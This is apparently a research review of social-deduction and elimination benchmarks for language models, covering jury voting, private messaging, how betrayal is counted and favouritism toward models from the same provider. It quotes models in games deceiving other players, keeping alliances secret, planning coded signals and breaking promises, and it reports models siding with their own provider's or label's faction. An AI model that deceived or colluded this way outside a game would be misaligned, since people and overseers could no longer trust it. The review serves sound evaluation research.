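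The range is close to the 0.6 and 0.4 in the worked example. If five jurors voted independently at the estimated rates, an OpenAI finalist would win about 70 percent of the time and an xAI finalist about 33 percent. So the choice of opponent can plausibly matter a lot in a real benchmark. But the estimates are averages over many opponents and do not show why jurors preferred some finalists. OpenAI's models may have argued better, made fewer enemies or reached the final against weaker rivals.

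Murphy says in the description of the game's design that aggressive play risks alienating the jury, which is why the rules should reward a balance between surviving and keeping people's goodwill. Murphy did not test this claim against the jurors' votes.

The game log discussed earlier shows why such a test would need some care. The two finalists, XTFR and PXBB, listed their elimination votes in their final speeches. Both had voted against QSZX, FDDZ and ZJLW in the rounds when those players left, and neither had voted against HQKM in the round when it left. WGWF was the only juror that just one finalist had helped remove, since XTFR voted against it in round 1 while PXBB voted against FDDZ. If jurors simply punished whoever had voted them out, the other four jurors would have had no reason to prefer either finalist.

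Broken promises distinguish the two finalists better than votes do. XTFR cited its vote against ZJLW, its partner since the first chat, as proof of its principles, but ZJLW could just as easily have taken this as an admission of betrayal.

PXBB gave the jurors a different explanation for the same vote, saying that it had voted against ZJLW in round 5 because of the quality of its pitch and had not acted on "jury threat" talk. The phrase suggests that players had mentioned the final jury when discussing whom to remove. PXBB's denial is weak evidence about its motive, because it needed the jurors' votes and ZJLW was one of the jurors.

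A researcher could search the 999 published logs for jurors whom only one finalist had voted to eliminate. If those jurors chose the other finalist much more than half the time, that would be consistent with a grudge but would not prove one, because players who vote against each other may have disagreed all along, and jurors may resent an ally's vote more than a rival's. Comparing jurors who had a pact with the finalist who voted against them to jurors who had none would help separate these explanations. Random immunity would give a cleaner test, because it sometimes prevents a finalist from voting against a player, regardless of their relationship.

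### Dead Last, where the survivors must agree

Dead Last has no jury, and its three finalists score only if they propose the same division of 100 points, which changes whom it is useful to keep. He and colleagues found that 40 percent of finals ended in agreement in 150 games with discussion, and almost none did in games without it.

A popular ally is a threat in a jury final, so player A would have a good reason to eliminate a popular player C. In Dead Last, nobody votes on who deserves to win, so C's popularity is harmless. A would have a good reason to keep C if C is easy to make a deal with, meaning that C will accept a division and then actually propose it.

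A more reliable partner can help a player more than a bigger share of the points. Suppose three finalists would split 100 points evenly if they agreed, and they agree 40 percent of the time. Each would expect about 13 points. If keeping a more dependable partner raised the agreement rate to 60 percent, each would expect 20. With the original partners, a player would need to raise its own share from a third to a half to expect 20 points.

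In a jury final, a grudge matters once the offended player is eliminated, because eliminated players vote and finalists do not. In Dead Last, it matters only if the offended player survives, because any survivor can deprive everyone of all 100 points. Betraying an ally in Dead Last is therefore safer if the ally is eliminated. The strict majority rule makes betrayal riskier, because an attack with too few votes leaves its target in the game.

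Players who want to agree can still fail to propose the same split. If the points have to be whole numbers, 100 does not divide evenly by three, so one player has to get an extra point. All three players could favour a nearly equal split and still propose giving that point to different players. If each picked at random among the three ways of giving out 34, 33 and 33 points, all three proposals would match only 11 percent of the time. He and colleagues measured 40 percent, which suggests that discussion often settles such details, though models may also agree on very unequal divisions.

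SocialGym would be a good place to test how the ending affects earlier votes, because the same ten models play both Survivor and Dead Last. He and colleagues found that models spared players they had just named as allies at rates from 79 to 98 percent, compared with 73 percent by chance. But the published rates pool the two games, so loyalty in Dead Last could hide a tendency to eliminate popular allies before Survivor's jury final. Separating the results would help, although the games also differ in how many votes it takes to eliminate a player. Isolating the effect of the ending would require paired replays of Survivor that differ only in the final, with players knowing which final to expect.

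## How much do private messages and their limits change the result?

A private message lets two players agree on a target without the target hearing. None of the five projects has measured how much this changes who gets eliminated. lechmazur ran the Elimination Game with and without private chat, but published too little about the version without it to compare the two. He and colleagues also ran a controlled test of how talking affects results, but the discussion they removed was public. The rest of the evidence comes from the rules and from messages in the game logs.

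### What the limits restrict

lechmazur does not say how the Elimination Game turns players' rankings into pairs, or whether the pairs change between the three private exchanges. In Agent Island, where each player picks its own partner, Murphy calls the fixed number of messages in a chat M.

The table compares a round with seven players left, which is the second round of the Elimination Game and the first of Agent Island.

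| | Elimination Game | Agent Island |
|---|---|---|
| Private chats | 3 pairs at a time, one player without a partner | 7, one started by each player |
| Most partners for one player | 3 if the pairs change between exchanges, otherwise 1 | 6 |
| Fewest partners for one player | 0 | 1 |
| Limit on messages | 3 exchanges | M messages per chat |
| Limit on words | 70, then 50, then 30 | None in the published procedure |
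| Timing | After public talk, just before the vote | Before the public pitches |

The two games differ in how many players can talk privately with a popular player at once. If everyone wants to talk to A in Agent Island, all six others can pick A, so A could promise safety to each of them in a single round. In the Elimination Game, only one player can talk to A at a time, and the others have to settle for someone lower on their lists.

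In the Elimination Game, whenever an odd number of players remain, one of them also has no partner in each private exchange. This matters most with three left, because two players can agree in private to remove the third, and their two votes are enough. In Agent Island, every player has at least one private chat, the one it starts, and anyone who suspects a plot can still speak against it in the pitches.

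Limits on partners also control how many players can learn of a plan before the vote. If the Elimination Game forms new pairs for each exchange, two players can know a plan after the first exchange, four after the second and all eight after the third, if everyone who hears it passes it on. If the pairs stay together, only two players can know it until the next round. In one logged message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told a partner that it had already approached P2 and that the two of them should win over P3 before the vote. This hints that partners change within a round, but Claude may have been referring to an earlier round.

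The message limit determines whether players can bargain. One message allows an offer, two allow a reply, and three allow the first player to answer a counteroffer. The first pact in the Agent Island log, between ZJLW and XTFR, needed all three. If the limit had been two, the chat would have ended before ZJLW could tell XTFR whether they had a deal.

Word limits restrict how complicated a plan can be. In the Elimination Game, DeepSeek R1 named a target, confirmed a pact and mentioned a shared place in the final in only 18 words ("Locked in. P3 today. Final two awaits"). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing with extended reasoning, used 45 words to explain why it suspected P7, name a player to recruit first and allow for a change of target if the plan met resistance. That message would fit in the 50-word exchange but not in the 30-word one. A tight limit should therefore do little harm to simple pacts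 and more to conditional plans, though nobody has tested this by changing the limit.

### Stronger alliances or more empty promises

Private chat can make an alliance much more effective. In the earlier example, where six players vote by plurality and everyone outside the alliance votes at random, two allies removed their target about 75 percent of the time. If one of them uses a private chat to recruit a third player, the figure rises to 99 percent, because the other three players would all have to vote for the same member of the alliance just to force a tie.

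The advantage shrinks when everyone has a private partner. Suppose the six players form three pairs, and each pair picks a target at random from the four players outside it. Two pairs pick the same player 37.5 percent of the time, and that player leaves with four votes. Otherwise, three players have two votes each. A given pair's target leaves only 46 percent of the time, and 62.5 percent of rounds end in a tie, compared with 42 percent if all six players voted at random.

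Someone has to leave every round, so private chat cannot make all the players safer at once. It can only help those who use it better than the others. The example also suggests that adding private chat could make the tie-break more important, unless pairs can coordinate with other pairs. In Agent Island, they can do this during the public pitches, which come after the private chats. In the Elimination Game, they can coordinate after the public statements only if the program re-pairs the players between exchanges.

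Private chat also makes it easier to promise the same thing to several players. If A promises five players that it will face each of them in the final, it can keep at most one of those promises. The five would notice the conflict immediately if A made the promises in public, but in private chat they have to tell each other what A promised to discover it.

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of promises. Two partners form one pair who could compare notes, but five partners form ten. If each pair has an independent 10 percent chance of comparing notes, A's risk of exposure is 10 percent with two partners and 65 percent with five. Extra private talk would help A make more promises but also give A's partners more chances to discover them. Which effect is stronger depends on how often models check what others have told them.

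The Elimination Game logs contain examples of both. DeepSeek R1 told a partner that they should eliminate P3 and "keep P6 trusting until we pivot", so the private channel strengthened one partnership by helping to deceive a third player. *A Game of Bots*, a web post about the same logs, describes a similar case, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret and created a false impression in public to influence another player's vote. The post sampled 100 messages and asked a language model for the three scariest, so it doesn't measure how common such behaviour is.

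In other messages, players catch someone who has promised too much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, noticed that P3 had mentioned alliances with P1, P5 and the player Claude was talking to. In another game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told P5 that P6 had just offered to take Claude to the final and eliminate P5, and concluded that P6 was playing both of them. P5 could not read Claude's chats with P6, so it had no way to check whether the offer was real or invented.

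Private messages do not always stay private. In several of the messages that lechmazur published, players complain that someone has passed on their conversations. In one, a player says that P1 shared exact copies of messages about eliminating P5 and P8. In another, a player says that P2 revealed private messages to the whole group. Some of these leaks may be deliberate, while others may happen because models lose track of who can see what. The complaints can also be mistaken. In one message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologized for seeming to accuse its partner of a leak.

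Even who talks to whom can reveal an alliance. In the 45-word message, Claude suspected P7 because the program had so often paired P7 with P2. The program pairs players partly by their stated preferences, so a player who keeps talking to the same ally may strengthen the alliance but also make it a more obvious target. Choosing a different partner each round would hide the alliance better but leave the allies less time to plan.

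These effects also make any betrayal rate that counts private chat partners as allies harder to interpret, because a longer list of partners includes more that a player never meant to protect.

### The Elimination Game without private chat

The public-only version of the Elimination Game should be the most direct evidence on private chat, but lechmazur published its results only as a chart image. The text of the page gives no ratings, ranks or number of games for this version, so the two leaderboards cannot be compared model by model.

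On the main leaderboard, GPT-4.5 Preview leads with a rating of 6.68, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 6.66. Claude 3.5 Sonnet follows at 6.32, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning at 6.03 and DeepSeek R1 at 5.68. Gemini 2.0 Flash is last of the 24 models at 3.22. The latest update listed there is from March 9, 2025, but SourcePulse shows later changes to the project, so there may be newer tables.

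Even with both sets of ranks, small differences would mean little. For most models, the rating's uncertainty, given as a standard deviation, is about 0.23. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is 14th with a rating of 4.80. If the public-only ratings were equally uncertain, its rating could differ by about 0.6 between versions by chance. On the main leaderboard, a change of that size would put it anywhere from 9th to 20th. Only a large move by one model, or a consistent pattern across many, would be good evidence that private chat had changed the ranking.

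Removing private chat would also cut the number of words a player can write each round by 65 percent, unless lechmazur lengthened the public phase. In the full game, a player that sends one message per exchange can write up to 80 words in public and 150 in private each round. Without private chat, a model might do worse because it had less room to explain itself, even if secrecy made no difference.

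The line-ups may have differed too, because some games on the main leaderboard included note-taking versions of models. It is unclear from the page whether these models also played in the games without private chat. A better comparison would use the same models and seats in both sets of games. The games without private chat would move the 150 private words into the public phase, so that the main difference was who could read them.

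Removing private chat wouldn't remove deception, because the ballots are secret and a player could still announce one target and vote for another. But a player could no longer tell two others different things without both hearing. Coded messages would also be harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that it and a partner signal to each other in public by comparing the group to a chess game, but the partner had to learn the code in private first.

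The published game log *Game 8df236fb* shows another format in which all messages are public. Five models each post five messages of two or three short paragraphs, then vote privately for a single survivor. When a player proposes a pact, the players it leaves out can read the proposal and, unless the discussion is nearly over, reply to it. No version of this format allows private messages, so its results cannot show what difference they would make.

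### SocialGym with and without discussion

In paired replays, He and colleagues compared 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last with discussion to the same number without it. For the silent games, they also deleted the discussion phase from the rules the models read. They kept the voting and the endings the same.

In Survivor, the share of ballots naming the player who left fell from 78 to 62 percent, or two or three fewer ballots per game if each game has 15. This measure does not show whether talking changed which player the models chose. He and colleagues could not use the winner as a measure because it varied too much between replays.

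The silent players agreed 62 percent of the time. That is close to the published chance baseline of 55 percent but well above the 44 percent expected if each player casts one random ballot. If the lower baseline is right, the models may have had similar reasons for choosing a target.

The effect was much larger in Dead Last. Without discussion, agreement on how to split the points fell from 40 percent of finals to 2 percent, or from about 60 finals to three if every game reached a final. No model won more than 2 percent of its games without discussion. If the finalists had all chosen a nearly equal split and placed the extra point at random, they would have matched 11 percent of the time. The silent finalists must therefore often have chosen other splits, possibly ones that gave themselves a larger share.

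These experiments compare public discussion with no discussion, so they do not isolate the effect of private chat. The public-only Elimination Game compares public talk alone with public talk plus private chat. The two effects can't be added together because the games have different rules and players. Private chat might change the result a lot when public talk is short, and very little when players have already agreed on a target in public.

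Silence also removes the reasoning that models write out when they speak, which could help them choose a vote even if nobody else reads it. He and colleagues replaced discussion with private reasoning in Werewolves, a game with hidden teams. The werewolves won 69 percent of games, close to the 73 percent they won in silence and well above the 56 percent they won with discussion. They did not run this control in Survivor or Dead Last, so lost reasoning could explain part of the drop in those games.

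The SocialGym results show that models can form alliances openly. In 322 cases, GPT-5-mini, the top-rated model, named an ally in a speech and its next vote could be checked. It did not vote against that ally in 98 percent of them. GPT-4o, which was rated second, had only 23 such cases, so a model can do well without often declaring allies openly.

Public speech is also an efficient way to gather votes. After GPT-5-mini first called for a vote against a player, 74 percent of the other players' votes went to that player, who left the game 69 percent of the time. A speech can reach five other players at once, while a private message reaches one. The target also hears the speech and can try to redirect the vote, but in these games that defence usually failed against GPT-5-mini.

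Private chat may therefore matter more for plans that depend on surprise, such as turning on an ally, than for removing a player most of the group already distrusts. To test this, researchers would need to replay games with and without private chat and record who had publicly named the target before the vote.

### A fixed limit of two contacts

None of the projects has published a test that varies the number of private messages or partners while keeping the other rules fixed. The closest experiment outside the five designs is in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which uses an exclusion game with nine, 12 or 25 players. In every round, each player votes to remove someone and sends one message to exactly two others, who read it in the next round.

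The researchers kept this limit at two throughout and varied the identity labels that players could see. The game is also cooperative, so it is not an elimination game in the sense used for the other benchmarks. The whole group succeeds if it removes enough players before time runs out, and nobody wins individually or loses anything by being removed.

The messages leave less room for deception than private chat. Both recipients get the same text, so a player cannot make them contradictory promises in the same round. Each message also includes the sender's actual vote, so the sender cannot claim to have voted for someone else. Both kinds of deception are possible in the Elimination Game and Agent Island.

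The effect of a contact limit may depend on group size. Two contacts are a quarter of the other players in a group of nine, but about 8 percent in a group of 25. If everyone who knows a plan tells two new players each round, three players know it after one round, nine after two and all 25 after three. In practice it would take longer, because some messages would go to players who already knew.

Without identity labels, only eight of 100 runs with the largest groups, which had 25 players, succeeded. But these groups also had a harder task. They had to remove 20 or 22 players in 30 rounds, while groups of nine had to remove six or seven in 20. At the start, each removal took 16 of 25 votes, compared with six of nine. The low success rate could come from any of these differences, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the contact limit.

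The number of recipients is a single setting in Del Giudice and colleagues' design, so a direct test would be easy. Running the same groups with one, two and four recipients would show how the number of recipients affects how quickly players converge on a target. Testing whether extra recipients also encourage empty promises would require letting players send each one a different message.

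## How do the rules change how much betrayal is counted?

Two models that behave identically can get different betrayal rates on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks differ in who counts as a partner and which votes they check. None of the five projects has measured betrayal before and after changing a single rule, so this section relies mostly on calculations from the rules, along with SocialGym's counts and three studies of broken promises in other kinds of game.

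### What each benchmark counts

For the Elimination Game, lechmazur reports two rates of what the project calls buddy betrayal, both only as charts. The betrayer's rate is how often a model votes against any of its private chat partners, and the victim's rate is how often those partners vote against it.

SocialGym first searches the public speeches in Survivor and Dead Last for players who declared an alliance with someone by name, then checks whether the speaker's next vote spared that ally. For calls for a joint vote, it checks whether the caller's next vote followed the call.

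Players in the Elimination Game can talk without promising each other anything. A player can end up with a partner it did not want, and some chats contain a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told one player that it had an alliance with P1, "but you're not part of it". Gemini 2.0 Pro turned down P5's offer because it sounded like a trap. Gemini 2.0 Flash told P6 "I'm voting you". If these messages were private, as they seem to be, a vote against any of these partners would count as a betrayal, although nobody had promised anything and P6 had been warned.

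The same definition misses some broken promises. If two partners agree to vote for P4 and one votes for P2 instead, the rate rises only if the defector had also chatted with P2. In the version without private chat, nobody has a chat partner, so no vote can count as a betrayal.

A high victim's rate may mean that a model is unpopular, and is weak evidence that it trusts other players too easily. Suppose six players remain and the other five all vote for A, who chatted with three of them that round. This counts as three betrayals, even if A had no agreement with anyone.

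### How often a random vote hits a partner

With n players left, each player has n − 1 legal targets. If k of them are partners, a random vote hits a partner with probability k/(n − 1).

| Players left | One partner | Two different partners | Three different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| 7 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
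| 3 | 50% | 100% | Not possible |

A player with one partner who votes at random has a 1 in 7 chance of voting against that partner among eight players, 1 in 3 among four and 1 in 2 among three. With three different partners, the chance of voting against one of them is 3 in 7 among eight players. Among four players it is certain, because every other player is a partner.

Surviving longer therefore raises the rate. With one partner per round, a player who leaves in round 1 casts one vote, with a baseline of 14 percent, while a player who reaches the final two casts six, with an average baseline of 27 percent. With as many different partners as possible, the baselines would be 43 and 71 percent.

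The differences in survival between real models are smaller than that. The points on lechmazur's leaderboard come in sevenths, so they probably record the share of seven opponents that a model outlasted. On that reading, GPT-4.5 Preview finished between third and fourth on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash between fifth and sixth. With one partner per round, a model that always finished fourth would have a baseline of 22 percent, and one that always finished sixth would have 17 percent, so survival alone could explain a gap of about five percentage points. The number of partners can matter far more. The fourth-placed model's baseline would be 66 percent if it had three different partners whenever it could.

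These figures assume that the benchmark checks whether each vote was against any of the voter's partners. lechmazur's definition leaves unclear whether it does, and how it treats repeat chats between the same two players. For example, with six players left, A might chat with B twice and C once, then vote to eliminate B.

| What the rate counts | A's result | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that hit any partner | 1 of 1 | 40% |
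| Different partners voted against | 1 of 2 | 20% |
| Chats followed by a vote against that partner | 2 of 3 | 20% |

Measuring betrayals per partner or per chat adjusts for how many partners a player has, since each partner has the same chance of receiving a random vote, but not for how long the player survives. That chance rises from 1 in 7 to 1 in 2 as players leave. If the rate also includes partners from earlier rounds, nearly everyone left near the end will be a partner, so nearly every vote will count as a betrayal.

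The same definition would also give different baselines in different games. In Agent Island, each of the seven players picks a chat partner. If they all picked at random, any two players would have a 31 percent chance of chatting, so a random first-round vote would hit a chat partner 31 percent of the time. In the Elimination Game's first round, a random vote by a player with one partner would hit that partner 14 percent of the time.

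### What SocialGym found

He et al. used the language model Qwen3.8-27B to label 4,769 speeches from 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. They gave the model each speech along with the rules, the phase of the game and the list of players, but not the full conversation.

| Model | Ally checks | Ally spared | Vote-call checks | Call followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 322 | 98% | 319 | 92% |
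| GPT-4o | 23 | 83% | 93 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 90% | 170 | 81% |
| Gemma3-27B | 75 | 92% | 257 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 91% | 106 | 88% |
| Gemma3-12B | 74 | 91% | 170 | 88% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 79% | 137 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 85% | 289 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46 | 83% | 175 | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 83% | 182 | 82% |
| Random voting | | 73% | | 25% |

The 73 percent baseline for sparing an ally is high because a random vote usually falls on someone else. It would be 80 percent with six players left, 75 percent with five and 67 percent with four. SocialGym stops eliminating players when three remain, so it never holds a three-player vote, where the baseline would be 50 percent.

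Overall, models followed vote calls 83 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. This is much stronger evidence that their statements predict their votes than the rate at which they spared allies, because following a call requires a vote for one particular target, while sparing an ally allows a vote for anyone else. But abandoning a call is often not a betrayal, because a caller who switches to a more popular target, as the stronger models usually did, may be helping the same allies.

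Some models declared too few allies for their betrayal rates to be reliable. GPT-4o spared a declared ally in about 19 of 23 checks, but a random voter would do at least that well about one time in five. Qwen3-1.7B had only 18 checks. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, accounts for 40 percent of all 796 checks and voted against a declared ally only about six times, so its loyalty is well established, at least toward allies it names in public.

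The labels seem fairly reliable. He and colleagues repeated the labelling with Claude Haiku 5.5 and with a program that matches fixed sentence patterns, and the rates at which players kept their declarations stayed within 2 points. They also hand-checked 40 labels that the program had missed and confirmed 34 (85 percent). These were probably harder cases than average, so the labels as a whole may be more accurate than that. The check does not measure how many declarations all the labellers missed.

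False ally labels distort the measured betrayal rate most for loyal models. Suppose a model votes against 2 percent of its real allies, but 15 percent of the players labelled as its allies are not allies, and it votes against those players at the chance rate of 27 percent. Its measured betrayal rate would be about 6 percent, three times the true rate.

### Betrayals that the rules force

An alliance with more members than there are places in the final has to break if it outlasts everyone else. In the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing with extended reasoning, wrote that in a four-person alliance "someone must be fourth in that hierarchy". If four allies are the last four players, all four must vote against an ally, and the remaining three must then do the same, which makes seven forced betrayals before the final two. In SocialGym's games, which stop at three players, the same alliance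 would be forced into four betrayals if everyone voted once. A two-player alliance can stay loyal to the end in either design.

Immunity with three players left can also force a player to vote against an ally. A re-vote between two tied players can do the same to anyone allied with both. In the Elimination Game's final, each juror has to vote against one of two finalists and may have chatted with both, but it is unclear from lechmazur's definition whether jury votes count as betrayals.

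A player with one ally among four remaining players can vote for either of the other two, so voting against the ally is a choice. That choice may be sensible if the ally would win over the jury. Gemini 2.0 Pro's treatment of P8 is harder to judge. With three players left, it told P8 that P8 had been a strong player "but now it's a two-against-one situation". Gemini could have voted with P8 instead, unless it had also promised to spare the third player.

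A player may be forced to break a promise that it could have avoided making. If XTFR's two understandings in the Agent Island log still stood when three players were left, it had to break one, although it didn't have to enter into both. A fair count would record when a player makes promises that may conflict, and separately record the vote that breaks one.

### Rules can change how many promises players make

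A model that makes more promises has more chances to break one. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this in a game without elimination, where five players contribute to a shared fund and elect a manager who can reward and punish them. When the manager had no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals, such as rewards for votes. When the manager earned five tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered them, and Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 player-rounds. GPT-4o offered none in either condition.

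Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow from the vote to the reward, both sides kept only 18 percent. The voter broke 39 percent and the manager broke 33 percent. A single betrayal rate would not show which side broke the deal. A manager who withholds a reward because the voter defected first is also not obviously a betrayer.

The rules can also change how honest a model is. When the researchers hid who had imposed a punishment, GPT-4o broke 2.4 percent of its promises about contributions and Grok broke 4.3 percent, both up from 0. Each setup had only five runs, so these changes could be noise. A higher betrayal rate after a rule change might come from how betrayals are counted, a larger number of promises, or a real change in behaviour, and the raw rate is not enough to tell these apart.

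Models may also differ in what they treat as a promise. In six repeated games, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models write a private plan, announce an action and then act. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding talk. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the deviations from announcements were already in the private plan. An elimination game could also ask for a private plan, which would help distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind after a persuasive speech.

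### A fairer measure

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful method for counting betrayal better. The researchers tested nine models in six one-round games with known payoffs. They worked out in advance which ways of breaking an announcement each situation allowed, then divided the number of breaks of each kind by the number of situations where that kind was possible. This prevents a game that offers few chances to cheat from making its players look honest. Models broke announcements in 56.6 percent of situations overall. They took 72.9 percent of the chances to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4 percent of the chances to gain at its expense. The researchers assigned the announcements, so these figures do not show how often models break promises they choose to make.

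In an elimination game, the same approach would start with explicit promises to spare a named player. For each vote, let L be the number of legal targets and P the number of those the voter has a current promise to spare.

- If P is zero, the vote offers no chance to break such a promise and stays out of the count.
- If P equals L, the rules force a break, which goes into a separate count.
- Otherwise the voter could have kept every promise, and a random vote would break one with probability P/L.

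Suppose A privately chats with B and C in each of the last three elimination rounds. With five players left, A has promised to spare B, and it votes for E, who leaves. With four left, A has promised to spare both B and C, and it votes for D, who leaves. With three left, A has to vote for B or C, so it must break a promise. A rate based on chat partners counts one betrayal in three votes. The fairer count lists the last vote separately as a forced break and shows no betrayals in the two votes where A had a choice. A random voter would average 0.92 betrayals across both. The fairer count also records how many players were left at each vote, so researchers can compare models at the same stage of the game.

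Promises to vote for a particular target need a separate count from promises to spare a player, because random voting breaks them more often. With six players left, a random voter breaks a promise to spare one player 20 percent of the time and a promise to vote for one player 80 percent of the time. The count also needs to record when each promise expires, since the pact between XTFR and ZJLW in the Agent Island log covered only one round. A promise that a player openly withdraws before the vote, or that the other side has already broken, belongs in a separate category.

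Researchers could apply this measure to games that models have already played. The Elimination Game's message logs are easy to search, and *A Game of Bots* gives a one-line command for sampling them. Labelling the promises is harder, because players in that game often agree only to stay "flexible" or "aligned", and no vote can clearly break such an agreement.

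## Does hiding the players' identities remove favouritism?

A model that is told it is playing against GPT or Claude can base its vote on what its training data contained about them, before anyone has made a move. Designers use anonymized labels to prevent votes based on a player's maker, fame or supposed strength. The labels hide each model's name but not its way of writing and arguing. In Agent Island, jurors saw random codes instead of names but still favoured finalists made by the same company as themselves.

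### Votes based on a name

In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 8 models*, eight openly named models voted once, with no earlier rounds to judge one another by. Five voted for GPT, and four of them described it as a strong or dominant competitor. Six of the models also played the same game in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, where they could see the first votes and change their own. All six ended up voting for GPT, including GPT itself, which decided to join the largest bloc. In another game Opper published under the same title, Grok received five of six votes, mostly because the others expected it to be unpredictable.

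Players can also vote for a well-known model because they expect others to. In the eight-player game, Claude voted for Gemini partly because it thought others would see a well-known model as a threat. In the first round of Agent Island, players have no similar reason to expect votes for a player labelled XTFR. Three games are only anecdotal evidence, but they include the kind of vote that such labels are meant to prevent.

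### Seat numbers, codes and first names

lechmazur labels players P1 to P8, which hides the maker but also marks each player's position. Murphy's random codes, such as PXBB, have no order and almost no meaning. First names are easier to follow in a conversation, but models may have learned to trust some names more than others.

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, measured this in Mini-Mafia, a hidden-role game with four players called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana. One is secretly the mafioso, one is a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and two are villagers. The mafioso removes a villager before anyone speaks. The remaining three players talk in public for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest.

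Across 14,000 games, Bob won 55.96 percent of the time, Alice 55.55, Charlie 54.16 and Diana 53.76. The gap between Bob and Diana is 2.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.7, so it is probably real. Costa and Vicente also report a mild advantage for male names, but it is only 0.4 points, less than its standard error.

They suggest adding the name to their formula for the probability p that the mafioso wins:

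logit(p) = v(m − d) + βₙ

Logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The mafioso's skill at deception is m, the detective's skill at getting the truth across is d, and v measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. The last term, βₙ, is the advantage of playing the mafioso under name n. It does not depend on m, d or v, so a trusted name helps weak and strong liars equally on the log-odds scale.

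Most elimination benchmarks are too small to detect a two-point effect. The model with the most games in Agent Island played 289, and over that many games the win rate of a player that wins one in seven would have a standard error of about two points. If the program redraws the names at random for every game, name bias adds noise but favours no model in the long run. A model that always played as Bob could keep a small advantage. That advantage might be larger than in Mini-Mafia, because an elimination game has several votes and trust can affect each one, but nobody has measured it.

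### When players can see a family name

The best controlled evidence on revealed identities comes from Del Giudice and colleagues' cooperative exclusion game, in which no player gains by sparing a model from its own family. The players came from up to five families of open-weight models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

The researchers ran 50 games for each setup and varied which model family names the players saw. Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and others saw shuffled ones, so a GPT-OSS model might be told that it was a Gemma model playing with other Gemma models. In further games, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

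To look for factions, the researchers recorded whether a player who received a message voted in the next round as the sender had. A program sorted the players into groups that tended to follow one another's votes. The researchers then scored how well these groups matched the labels, from 0 (no more overlap than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives the results for 12-player games with three players from each family.

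| What players saw | Match with visible labels | Match with true families |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | No labels to match | 0.05 |
| True family names | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Players formed factions based on whatever label they saw, even a colour with no reputation. The pattern held across group sizes and in a second game, in which players elected a leader. Factions formed in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

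In one game with shuffled names, a GPT-OSS model labelled Gemma treated the labels as teams. It proposed removing a player labelled Gpt, which would cut that faction from three players to two and leave the others at three. Groups succeeded less often when players had labels. Among groups of 12, 82.5 percent succeeded without labels, compared with 50 percent with true names and 57.5 percent with shuffled names. Among groups of nine, 100 percent succeeded without labels, compared with 89 percent with true names and 95 percent with shuffled names.

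When the researchers asked four models without labels which family they belonged to, only 28 of 80 answers were correct. After reading a false label, the models repeated it in 186 of 240 answers. DeepSeek also misidentified itself in the eight-player Opper game, explaining its vote "As Claude". These errors make it less likely that an unlabelled player works out its own maker and then looks for other models from the same maker. In the unlabelled groups of 12, no message named a family.

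These were fairly small models in a cooperative game, and a prize for a single winner could make players either more eager to find allies or more suspicious of them. Still, the colour result suggests that any tag several players share might create a team, so each player should have its own label, as in Agent Island and the Elimination Game.

### Same-provider votes in Agent Island

Murphy tested whether jurors favoured finalists from their own provider in the final vote. The analysis covers only finals between models from two different providers, so a juror from either provider had to choose between its own provider's finalist and a rival's. Each juror-finalist pair counts as one observation, for a total of 3,601. A final has at most ten such pairs, so the data come from at least 361 games.

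The regression is

yᵢⱼ = Σₚ αₚ · 1[finalist j comes from provider p] + β · sᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The outcome yᵢⱼ is 1 if juror i voted for finalist j and 0 otherwise, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the two share a provider and 0 otherwise. Each αₚ is the probability that a juror from another provider votes for a finalist from provider p, so a provider's general popularity is not counted as favouritism. The coefficient β is the increase in that probability when the juror and finalist share a provider, and εᵢⱼ is the residual.

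Murphy clustered the standard errors by game. Jurors in the same game receive the same speeches, and a vote for one finalist is a vote against the other, so ten observations from one final contain less information than ten from separate games.

Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider, with a 95 percent interval of 4.7 to 11.8. A second regression estimated the extra support separately for each provider.

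| Finalist's provider | Extra support from its own provider's jurors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI finalists, but only the OpenAI estimate is clearly above zero. The p-values imply 95 percent intervals of roughly −3 to 24 points for Google, −2 to 17 for xAI and −2 to 9 for Anthropic. Google's jurors could therefore have no preference or a stronger one than OpenAI's. The Anthropic estimate is more precise and makes a preference as strong as OpenAI's unlikely.

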